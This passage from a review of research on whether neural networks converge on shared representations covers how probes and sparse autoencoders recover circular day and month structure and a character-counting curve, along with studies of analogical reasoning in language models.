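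Without weight decay, none of the 48 pairs of autoencoder runs at each finite sample size met the researchers' standard for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably on all three measures with 4,096 or more examples.

The choice of objective has a different effect. Shi and colleagues compared the contrastive loss from the previous section with another, called the spectral contrastive loss, in an idealised model with a finite set of items. As the data grow, a squared distance of D under the usual loss becomes

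2(1 − e^(−D/(2t)))

under the spectral loss, where t is the temperature. If t is 0.5, distances of 0.5 and 2 become 0.79 and 1.73. Their order stays the same, so the two learners have the same neighbours, but their CKA stays below 1. This would explain shared neighbourhoods without shared geometry, though only with a great deal of data. In simulations with 270 million examples, none of 96 pairs agreed exactly on the order of distances among eight test items. With 17 billion, 94 did.

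Trained image networks contradicted several of these predictions. Shi and colleagues expected networks without weight decay to disagree about neighbours at the layer they tested, but with 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs agreed. They expected networks with the two contrastive losses to agree about neighbours, but with 500,000 images, all 64 pairs disagreed. Fitting a rising curve removed a median of 15% of the mismatch left by a straight-line fit, whereas the theory predicts 100%. The theorems show that the training method and objective can each prevent agreement, but they don't yet predict when this happens in ordinary networks.

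Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, explain shared neighbourhoods differently. They suppose that each item has a few attributes and that every network represents the item as a weighted sum of directions for those attributes. Two items that share many attributes are then close in every good network, but their exact distance depends on the weights, which vary between networks. As evidence, they report that features from sparse autoencoders often agree more across models than the original activations do. They also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more on more common words, which is expected if a shortage of examples adds noise. But the explanation assumes that all the networks encode the same attributes, which is a large part of what needs explaining.

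### From agreement to a source in the world

Huh and colleagues connected their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories progressively reveal the structure of the world. Inferring from models' agreement that they have captured this structure requires ruling out other shared causes, including the habits of the people who produced the data. For example, two models trained on Wikipedia could both represent years as a curve with kinks at the world wars, but those kinks reflect what editors chose to write about as well as what happened.

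Koepke and colleagues say that models trained on overlapping internet data can be expected to agree on broad categories. The comparisons between existing vision and language models didn't vary the training data while keeping the design fixed, so they can't separate the effects of shared data and shared engineering. Koepke and colleagues also suggest an alternative to a single Platonic reality, based on the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in its own perceptual world. These worlds, such as a tick's world of warmth and a bat's world of echoes, may overlap only in part.

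A philosophical objection would remain even if the data had nothing in common. Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that agreement between models does not settle what their representations are about, and they illustrate this with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. An internal state might occur when a system sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state could mean "dog", which would make its response to the horse an error, or "dog or badly lit horse", which would make both responses correct. A second system that responds to the same animals in the same way would agree perfectly with the first under either reading.

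Landau and Keren accept that models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their observations, but they object to treating this as evidence that the models represent reality itself. They favour theories of meaning on which what a state represents depends on its function, including how other parts of the system use it to succeed at a task. The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that learning can give a state such a function, so states in artificial networks might represent things even though the networks didn't evolve. But comparing two networks' similarity matrices cannot establish what either network represents, because a similarity matrix doesn't show how the rest of a network uses its states.

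## Recovering the structure from inside a network

To find out which similarities a network uses, researchers look for structure in its activations, then change those activations and observe the output. For the days of the week, the procedure might run as follows:

1. Collect activations. Run the network on many sentences that mention a day, and save the activations at one layer.
2. Find directions or curves along which the activations vary with the day.
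3. Relate them to one another, for example by measuring whether Monday is nearer to Tuesday than to Thursday.
4. Predict behaviour from the distances. If Monday is nearer to Tuesday, the network should confuse those two days more often.
5. Intervene. Move an activation from Monday's position to Tuesday's, and check whether the output changes as predicted.

### Probes

A probe is a small model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a known property of the input from the activations. To look for a circle of days, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, trained a matrix P to minimise

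Σ ‖Px − (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))‖²,

where x is an activation vector and α is the number of the day, from 1 to 7. If the fit is good, P gives each day's position on the circle.

A probe finds only the shape that the researcher chose in advance. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, trained a linear probe to predict how many characters a language model had read since the last line break. The model represents these counts along a twisted curve, but the probe still had an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, because a weighted sum of the curve's coordinates happens to approximate the count. The high R² therefore doesn't show that the model represents the count along a straight line.

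A flexible probe can impose an arrangement that the network doesn't have. If seven points lie in a space of six or more dimensions, a linear map plus a constant can normally place them around a circle in any order. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so a probe could put the average activations for the seven days in calendar order whether or not the network does. Engels and colleagues reduced this risk by giving the probe only the top five principal components, the directions along which the activations varied most.

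Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, used a check that requires no probe. They found that the shortest loop through the average activations for the seven days visits the days in calendar order. Seven points have 360 possible loops, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of directions from a learned dictionary, z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where each zᵢ is the activity of one feature and is never negative. The dictionary usually has many more directions than x has dimensions, but only a few features are active for any one input. Training reduces the loss

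L = ‖x − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖² + λ × (number of active features).

The first term measures how badly the sum reconstructs x, and λ sets the penalty for each active feature. Because the number of active features does not change smoothly, designers use a substitute such as the sum of the activities, or keep only the k most active features (a TopK SAE).

This penalty affects which features the SAE learns. Suppose the days lie evenly around a circle, with Monday at the top. A dictionary with four directions (up, down, left and right) can reconstruct every day perfectly, but six of the seven days need two active features, which incurs a penalty of 2λ. With seven directions, one per day, each day needs only one active feature and the penalty is λ. The loss is therefore lower with a separate feature for each day, even though all seven days lie in one plane.

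To recover the circle, the researcher has to work out which features belong together. Engels and colleagues did this by linking every pair of dictionary directions whose cosine was above a threshold and treating each connected set as a group. In the seven-day example, neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62 and days three apart have a cosine of −0.90. A threshold of 0.5 links each day only to its two neighbours, but these links still connect all seven days into one group.

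Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that angle can mislead, because features that cover different parts of one curve may point in quite different directions. They grouped features by joint activity instead. Let sᵢ be +1 when feature i is active and −1 when it is not. They fitted the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ).

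hᵢ accounts for how often each feature is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two features. Suppose there are only two features, each active for 10% of inputs. If they were independent, both would be active for 1% of inputs, and J would be 0. If both are active for 9%, J is 1.67. If both are active for only 0.1%, as features for Monday and Tuesday might be, J is −0.63. A strong link of either sign suggests that two features belong to the same concept. Negative links count because features that divide up a curve tend to exclude one another.

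Bhalla and colleagues compared the methods on three features each for colours, days and temperature. Grouping features by joint activity separated the three concepts clearly, but grouping them by angle did not. The test covered only nine features, though, and grouping by angle did find circles in the models that Engels and colleagues studied. The Ising method also found a group nobody had been looking for, whose features tracked how uncertain a scientific measurement was.

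### Circular days and months

Engels and colleagues searched two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They reconstructed the activations from one group of features at a time and tested whether each resulting shape was reducible. A shape is reducible if some rotation splits it into statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that are never active together, as features for different dog breeds might be. A circle cannot be split into independent parts, because a point's horizontal position limits its vertical position to two values.

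In GPT-2, days, months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. These circles ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups on the tests of reducibility. Days and months also formed ordered circles in Mistral. The section on text statistics explains why months form a circle. Engels and colleagues could not explain why they had found so few other shapes that people could interpret.

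They then asked the models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, answered 29. On similar questions about months, Mistral answered 125 of 144 correctly and Llama answered 143. GPT-2 got only 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions right, so a network can have both circles without being able to calculate with them.

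To test whether Mistral and Llama use the circle, the researchers moved a day's activation to another day's position on it and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the questions. If Monday moves to Thursday, for example, "two days from Monday" should give Saturday. In early layers, this intervention changed the answers almost as much as replacing the day's whole activation vector. The effect faded at about layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the question.

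The plane the SAE found worked nearly as well as the probe's at layer 8 of Mistral. Moving the day within the probe's plane gave the new answer an average lead of 2.58 over the old one in the model's scores, which makes it about 13 times as probable. The SAE's plane gave a lead of 2.01. The SAE's plane was also less specific to one layer. When the researchers used the same planes at layer 6, the SAE's gave a lead of 2.32, while the probe's had almost no effect.

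### The character-counting curve

Gurnee and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. In text with lines of up to 50 characters, a line that already has 42 cannot fit a space and an eight-letter word, which would bring it to 51. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to compute the character count from the length of each token. The researchers rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model usually predicted the breaks correctly.

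A relative of the SAE, with 10 million features, had ten that tracked the count. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. The researchers also averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. These averages formed a twisted curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among them. Reconstructing the activations from the ten features alone gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

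The curve twists because six dimensions are too few for 150 values. Ideally, each count would be similar to its neighbours and unrelated to the rest, but that would require many dimensions. In a few dimensions, the best approximation has ripples, so counts a moderate distance apart have negative similarity and counts further apart have positive similarity again.

Two interventions tested whether the model uses this six-dimensional space. When the researchers deleted it, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also took a line of 42 characters and changed its apparent length to c by replacing the activation a with

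a − μ₄₂ + μ_c,

where μ_c is the average activation for a count of c. Making this change within the six dimensions, at three neighbouring layers and the last two tokens, was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, then compare the count with the line width. Each head rotates one curve against the other so that their inner product is large when the difference between count and width falls within a certain range. Together, several heads with different ranges give a precise estimate of the space left on the line. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, T-Tech's follow-up on open models, also reports features active over limited ranges of positions, and warns that automatically generated feature labels often miss the features' role in counting.

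### Predicting outputs from distances

If a network uses the distances between concepts, those distances should predict how its outputs differ. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked the model questions about days, months, letters and ages, averaged the activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's output probabilities, then measured how well distances in the activations matched distances along the output curve.

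They also steered the model from one answer to another, either along the activation curve or in a straight line. The last two columns show how far the outputs strayed from the curve of normal outputs (lower is better).

| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Straying, along the curve | Straying, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
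| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve from Tuesday to Friday moved probability through Wednesday and Thursday in turn, while steering in a straight line made the probability jump between days that are not neighbours. On a perfect circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Tuesday to Friday is 22% of the radius from the centre, so it is almost equally close to every day.

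The researchers also worked backwards, searching for activations that would move the outputs along their normal curve. In the experiment on days, the activation curve explained 77% of the variation in the path they found, compared with 42% for a straight line. But all these experiments on Llama changed activations at layer 28 of 32, where activations and outputs are bound to correspond fairly closely because the layer is near the output. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how the model represents days in earlier layers.

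### Are there positions between the days?

A smooth curve through seven averages has to pass through the gaps between them, whether or not the network uses those gaps. Engels and colleagues had some evidence that it does, since the phrase "very late on Monday" moved Mistral's activation for Monday towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues tested whether networks use the gaps, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle.

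Moving the activation steadily around the circle at layer 2 changed the later layers and the output in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days. Neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, but clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3°, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by a similar amount.

The researchers then used sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", which the model completes with an hour. Moving the model's representation of Wednesday halfway to a neighbouring day on the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. The researchers also took a direction outside the circle from the difference between late and early times. Moving the representation by the same amount in that direction changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day, but not as positions between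 days on the circle.

The gaps did not represent uncertainty either. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty moved the activation towards the centre of the circle, not around it. In ordinary web text, the activations for each day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from the surrounding words, which shifted all seven days together. Subtracting that shift left seven distinct clusters.

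These results fit separate states, but the step-like response is weaker evidence than the rest because part of it came from the model's output scores for the names of the days. Days are also unusually discrete. Colours or character counts, which Gupta and colleagues did not test, might fill the gaps on their curves.

### Llama adds months as ordinary numbers

A network can represent the months in a circle that affects its answer without calculating the answer by rotating around that circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B calculates the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by rotating August halfway around the circle.

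They identified the activations that carry the result at layer 18 and swapped them between questions. Activations from "6+8=" made the model answer "February" to a question about months. Activations from "six months after August" made it answer 14, or sometimes 114, to an addition problem. Counting three months or fifteen months from the same starting point leads to the same month, but activations from the two questions produced different numbers when swapped into an addition problem. For questions the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the swap still produced the correct sum (here, 30) 63% of the time. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

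Twenty-eight neurons at layer 18, about 0.2% of those in that part of the layer, do much of the adding. They fall into clusters that represent the sum on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The circle with period 10 puts 14 in the same place as 4 and opposite 9, whereas the month circle would put 14 with 2, since both give February. The similarities therefore change between layers, and a researcher who looked only at the circle for August would get them wrong at the addition step. At the last token of the question, a circle for the answer appears only at layers 22 to 25.

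This is compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, which changed the starting day or month in earlier layers, because the model could read a number from its position on the circle before adding. The two studies also used slightly different Llama models. A weakness of the newer study is that steering the sum with these circles alone required making them ten times their normal size, so the model probably uses other information as well.

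### How the tool shapes the result

An SAE's penalty on active features favours one feature per day of the week, however the network represents the days, so the SAE's features partly reflect its own loss. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and changed only their random initial weights. In one case, two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features.

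The features an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found features in larger SAEs that smaller ones had missed, but they could split some of the larger SAEs' features further. When they trained a second SAE on the dictionary of the first, it broke a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". There may therefore be no single dictionary size at which an SAE gives a complete list of basic features.

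Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that each SAE design also favours concepts of a certain shape. Some designs work best when a flat boundary separates one concept from the rest, and others work best when the concepts differ in angle. Bhalla and colleagues illustrated this with the days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B. A TopK SAE divided the space around the days by angle, whereas a standard SAE used flat boundaries. The network was the same in both cases, so by the test in the first section, whoever chose the SAE supplied the difference.

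Bhalla and colleagues reply that unstable features can still describe a stable shape. For example, one dictionary might have four directions at right angles in the plane of a circle, and another might have the same four turned by 45°. Both can reconstruct every point on the circle, but the closest match between their directions has a cosine of only 0.71. Comparing the features one by one would suggest that the dictionaries capture different structure, although they describe the same plane. This could explain some of the instability, but they did not test it by retraining SAEs. It also doesn't explain why an SAE would miss a concept that has a single direction.

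Recovery must also succeed under certain conditions. Suppose two networks have the same features but mix them differently across their units. Longon and colleagues prove that the recovered feature activities will match between the networks, apart from order and sign, if few features are active at once, each network mixes them in a sufficiently regular way, and the method finds the exact sparse solution. Ordinary SAEs only approximate that solution. Bhalla and colleagues prove a related result for curves. It requires the cosine between any two dictionary directions to be below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value, where k is the number of dimensions the curve occupies. For a circle, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3. A dictionary with one direction per day of the week exceeds this limit, because the cosine between neighbouring days is 0.62.

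All five SAE designs that Bhalla and colleagues tried on Llama spread each curve over many partly redundant features instead of representing it compactly. With calendar years, most SAEs had some features that responded to the last digit and others that responded to the decade, so no single feature showed that the years form a curve.

Several checks reduce the risk of mistaking the tool's assumptions for the network's structure:

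- Retrain the SAE from different random weights, and compare the planes that groups of features span as well as the individual directions.
- Repeat the analysis with another SAE design, and with a method that uses no SAE, such as averaging the activations for each value.
- Compare the results with those from an SAE whose weights are random, as Longon and colleagues did when they measured the similarity of networks.
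- Compare each intervention with a random change of the same size.

The circle of days and the counting curve do well on these checks. Researchers found the circle with both probes and SAEs, and averaging and dictionary features gave almost the same counting curve. Gurnee and colleagues also compared deleting the counting space with deleting a random space of the same size. But in both cases the researchers could label every input with the right day or count. For a concept that nobody has thought of, there are no labels to average over, so researchers would depend much more on the SAE.

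### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that good outputs do not guarantee a well-organised network. They studied small networks that each draw one picture, such as a skull, by computing the colour of each point from its coordinates. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing which ones to breed. They trained others by gradient descent, the usual method, to draw the same pictures.

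The evolved and trained networks produced nearly identical outputs but represented them differently inside. Each hidden unit, like the output, has a value at every point, so the researchers could display it as a picture. The evolved networks tended to represent a regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, once and reuse it, while the trained networks tended to build it from separate pieces and to mix unrelated parts of the picture in the same units. Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' pattern a fractured entangled representation and suggest that it could harm generalisation and creativity in large models.

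The comparison shows that the same output can come from very different internal structures, at least in small networks, but it doesn't isolate the cause of the difference. The evolved networks were produced by a different search method and also passed through a long series of other pictures that people had liked, while the trained networks had a single target from the start. Reusable parts are also of little use to a network that only has to draw one picture. Large language models have to handle many related tasks, which might lead them to share structure, as Llama does when it uses the same neurons to add numbers, months, days and hours. But that is only one example, and other parts of the model could still be fractured.

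### Testing whether two networks share a mechanism

Researchers need another way to compare networks if equal outputs do not imply equal mechanisms and similarity scores can mislead (see the section on measurement). *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a test called Congruity, which doesn't require a description of either mechanism. It relies on the idea that changing parts of a network that do not matter for a task leaves its mechanism the same.

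In each round, the researcher makes two variants of network A and two of network B by altering such parts. A linear similarity measure then determines whether a variant of A is at least as close to the other variant of A as it is to a variant of B. The same comparison starting from B completes the round. If s is the number of times in n rounds that a network's own variant is at least as close, then

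Congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two networks share a mechanism, their variants should be hard to tell apart. Each network's own variant is then closer in about half the comparisons, so s is about n and the score is near 1. With 10 rounds, and so 20 comparisons, the score is 0.3 if a network's own variant is closer in 17 of them and 0 if it is closer in all of them.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers whose mechanisms they had written. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their algorithms sorted the list and two counted duplicates, and they made 100 variants of each. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

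They then used GPT-2 and Pythia models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The average score between the families was 0.13. Within them it was 0.73 and 0.92, even though the models ranged from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. If this holds more widely, researchers could study a mechanism in a small model and apply the result to a larger one.

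The test still depends on knowing which parts of a network do not matter, and for the language models that came from earlier studies of their circuits. Middling scores are also hard to interpret. Comparing next-word prediction in ordinary text with part-of-speech labelling gave a score of 0.48 in GPT-2, slightly higher than the average for two different ways of sorting a list.

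## Analogy in language models

The circles and curves in the previous section arrange the values of a single concept, such as the day of the week. Analogy requires a system to match relations between things that may have little else in common. Word vectors can match king with queen because one relation corresponds to roughly the same step between vectors, but a letter-string puzzle or a comparison of two stories usually involves several relations at once. Researchers first argued about whether language models could solve such analogies, and later looked inside the models to see how.

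### GPT-3 and the first test scores

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared university students with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. They used four kinds of problem:

- 3 × 3 grids of digits with one cell missing, modelled on a well-known intelligence test, Raven's Progressive Matrices;
- letter-string puzzles like Copycat's;
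- verbal analogies with four terms;
- short stories, where the solver had to choose the one that shared the original's deeper relations.

GPT-3 had no special training for these problems, but it did better than the average student on the grids and the letter strings. When solvers had to write the missing grid cell themselves, GPT-3's odds of being right were 1.88 times the students'. If the students got 60% right, for example, GPT-3 would get about 74% right. The odds ratio for letter strings was 1.76. Some students beat GPT-3, and one solved every grid.

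The same problems were also hard for GPT-3 and the students. A letter-string problem gets harder when the second string differs from the first in more ways, for example by running backwards or doubling each letter. Each such difference, which Webb and colleagues call a generalisation, roughly halved GPT-3's odds of a correct answer and cut the students' odds by about a third. Across subtypes of letter-string problem, GPT-3's accuracy correlated with the students' at 0.70.

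In these tests, GPT-3 received each grid as digits, so it did not have to work out which shapes and sizes mattered, as people must with Raven's pictures. Chalmers and colleagues had made a similar objection to SME. GPT-3 had also learned from more than 400 billion tokens of text, in which the alphabet very often appears in its usual order. It might therefore have solved the letter-string problems because it was familiar with that order, without any general ability to match relations.

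### The altered-alphabet dispute

An early criticism, *Response* (2023), tested this with larger intervals between letters and a made-up alphabet. People still did well on the changed problems, but GPT-3 did badly on all but two of the six types, removing a repeated letter and sorting. Removing a repeated letter requires only noticing that two letters are the same, so the order of the alphabet doesn't matter. This doesn't explain the result for sorting, which depends on that order.

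Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version of the test. They made 28 alphabets by reordering 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and others by replacing the letters with symbols. They gave the problems to GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 263 people, and included the new alphabet in each prompt.

One of their alphabets swaps b and u, so it begins a, u, c, d and later runs q, r, s, t, b, v. Suppose "a u c d" changes to "a u c e", and the solver must change "q r s t" in the same way. The rule is to replace the last letter with its successor, which gives "q r s b". A solver that relies on the ordinary alphabet would answer "q r s u".

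On the simplest problems, people's accuracy stayed high with the new alphabets, but the models' fell sharply. The difference was less clear on problems with more generalisations, because both people and models did badly on those even with the ordinary alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell also asked the models which letter came before or after a given letter in each new alphabet. The models usually answered correctly, so they could identify the new order even though they often failed to use it in an analogy.

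The other tests gave mixed results. Moving the missing cell away from the bottom right corner of a grid reduced the models' accuracy sharply but not people's. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to either, which counts against the idea that the models had memorised patterns of numbers. In the story tests, the order of the answer options affected the models but not people, and rewording the stories seemed to affect the models more than it affected people.

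A few months before that study appeared, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* to two earlier commentaries that used altered alphabets. They argued that the critics had misunderstood some of the original materials, and that language models could also solve the altered problems. Much of what Lewis and Mitchell later found is compatible with this, because a model can solve an unfamiliar version of a problem but do so less reliably than the familiar one. However, the GPT models' sharp drop on simple problems shows that they depended on familiar material more than people did, at least when the models had to answer immediately. Lewis and Mitchell did not test models trained for reasoning, or prompts that asked for intermediate steps, so their results provide little evidence about current systems.

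### What later scores can show

ARC-AGI is a series of tests of abstraction. In the first version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In December 2024, ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reported that o3, a model OpenAI had trained for reasoning, scored 75.7% within the test's cost limit and 87.5% with far more computing power.

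These scores make it hard to argue that language models cannot discover and apply unfamiliar rules, but they are weaker evidence about similarity structure. The same model went from 75.7% to 87.5% because it was given more computing. A model can also write out and test many hypotheses before it answers, so a correct answer need not come from a single comparison of representations. The scores alone also don't show how much practice a model had on similar puzzles during training.

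*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) studies analogies between stories that people wrote to illustrate proverbs. Two stories count as analogous if they illustrate the same proverb, whatever their characters and settings. Each model scored 20 candidate stories for how well each matched a given story.

The researchers measured the ranking by mean average precision, which is 1 when every true match comes before every other story. If two true matches are in first and fourth place, the precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the second, for an average of 0.75. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, scored 0.82. Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters scored 0.35. Given one true match and one other story, the small models put the true match first less than half the time, which is no better than guessing.

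### When a probe does better than the model's answers

A model might represent an analogy internally but fail to use it when answering. McGovern and colleagues looked for this in the Llama models by training probes on their activations. On the proverb stories, the best probe scored 0.35, about the same as the models' own answers.

Probing and prompting gave very different results on a second task. The models had to find parallel phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons, such as "satiety might thirst" and "strength might be weakened". The best probe of the smallest Llama scored 0.93, but the model's answers scored 0.18. McGovern and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the parallels but can't use them when prompted.

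Their control undermines this conclusion. Parallel phrases usually appear close together in a sermon, and a method that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98. The researchers took the activations after the model had read the whole sermon, so nearby phrases could have similar representations because they share a context, and the probe could have succeeded by detecting closeness. The prompts listed the candidates in random order, which removed most of the distance clue. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.90 and 0.91 on the same prompts, so the phrases contain enough information to identify the parallels, but the small model may never have represented it.

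### From *Persuasion* to George Orwell

In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) used both probes and interventions to study how Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B process prompts such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", whose answer is George Orwell.

The researchers first removed analogies if the model could not complete a prompt such as "The author of 1984 is", because a wrong answer might only reflect missing knowledge. They also removed those where the model answered "George Orwell" to "1984 is to" alone, since a correct answer might not involve the first pair. For each model, they then took 500 of the remaining analogies that it answered correctly and 500 that it got wrong.

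To find where the necessary information was, they blocked the last token from attending to each earlier part of the prompt, over a fifth of the layers at a time. They also copied a word's representation into a new prompt designed to make the model describe it. For Qwen2.5-14B, the results suggest the following route:

1. The model reads "Persuasion is to Jane Austen". By the middle and upper layers, the representation of "Jane Austen" contains facts about her and also the relation "author of". Blocking attention to "Persuasion" then makes little difference.
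2. The relation has to reach the second half of the prompt, partly through the word "as".
3. The representation of "1984" contains facts about the book, and in successful cases also the relation.
4. The last token collects information from "Jane Austen" and, in slightly later layers, from "1984".
5. The model outputs "George Orwell".

The process can fail at the first step. When the model answered wrongly, the facts about Jane Austen and *1984* were usually present, but the relation was missing more often. This evidence is indirect, because the prompt used to read the relation from "Jane Austen" also contained the word "Persuasion", so the model might have worked out the relation while answering that prompt.

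Replacing the first pair is a better test. For three relations (author, composer and official language), the researchers took analogies that a model had got wrong and replaced the first pair with one from an analogy it had got right. For example, they might replace *Persuasion* and Jane Austen with another book and its author. If the answer then becomes correct, the model had probably failed to extract the relation from the original pair.

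The model can also fail at the second step, by extracting the relation but not applying it to *1984*. For the answers that were still wrong, the researchers copied the representation of the second item, such as "Jane Austen", into the position of "as".

| Wrong answers corrected (%) | Llama-2-13B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a new first pair | 32.3 | 38.4 | 35.6 |
| By copying, as a share of the rest | 25.9 | 38.1 | 30.5 |
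| In total | 49.8 | 61.9 | 55.3 |

Copying worked best from the early and middle layers of "Jane Austen" into the early layers of "as", which left enough later layers for the model to use the relation. The researchers tried every combination of layers and reported the best one, so the figures for copying probably overstate the effect. The results still suggest that applying a relation is a separate difficulty from finding it. Lee and colleagues contrast this with people, who can usually apply a relation fairly easily once they have identified it.

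### Matching the parts of two stories

The author example needs only one relation. To study larger structures, Lee and colleagues gave models a story and two candidates, one analogous and one that used similar nouns. They counted mutual best matches, which are pairs of tokens, one from the original and one from the candidate, that are each most similar to the other. If the original has 10 tokens, the candidate has 8 and there are 4 such pairs, the score is 4/8 = 0.5.

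When the model chose correctly, the analogous story had more mutual matches with the original than the misleading one, especially in the middle layers. In one example, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". When the model chose wrongly, the misleading story had more matches in most layers. A linear probe also distinguished analogous pairs from misleading ones in layers 20 to 30 of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, with an average accuracy of 82.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

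Mutual matching resembles SME's rule that each item may correspond to only one other. But SME also requires that when two relations match, the things they relate match too, and the score does not check this. "Water" and "air" could match simply because they play similar grammatical roles in their sentences. The researchers did not test whether changing the matches changes the model's choice, so the matches may accompany a correct choice without causing it.

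### Abstract roles in Llama 3

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested language models on patterns of randomly chosen words, so that associations between particular words could not help. Each prompt followed the pattern ABA or ABB. For example, after "cat dog cat" and "sun cup sun", a model should complete "pen map" with "pen". Llama 3 70B was right 95% of the time.

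Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that appear to solve the task in order:

1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the third word of each example with the first two. The second "cat" matches the first word, so these heads give it the role A.
2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" look at the third position in the examples and predict that the next word will also have the role A.
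3. In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the word with the role A in the incomplete example, which is "pen".

To test whether the early heads represent a role or just a word, the researchers used pairs of prompts such as "cat dog cat" (ABA) and "dog cat cat" (ABB). The third word is "cat" in both, but its role is A in the first and B in the second. When they copied activations from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt, the model moved from "pen", the ABA answer, towards "map", the ABB answer. This is what should happen if the activations encoded the role, since copying only the word "cat" should not change the answer.

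When the researchers removed the most important heads of any of the three kinds, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead removed the least important heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to get the same effect. The mechanism therefore contributes to the answer. The evidence from stories could not establish this.

The roles are not perfectly abstract. In the similarity matrix for the early heads, outputs grouped mainly by role, but outputs for the same word were also somewhat similar. This might explain why the content of a problem still affects a model's reasoning. The task is also much simpler than SME's analogy between water and heat, because its only relation is whether two words are the same.

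### How shared relations and properties produce analogies

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* shows how a model can learn to match items across two categories. In the training data, both categories had the same pattern of relations, much like Hinton's two families. A special token, f, meant "the counterpart of". In the standard set-up, each category had 10 items, and the model had to predict a counterpart it had not seen in training.

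When the model succeeded, it did so by approximate vector addition:

counterpart ≈ item + f.

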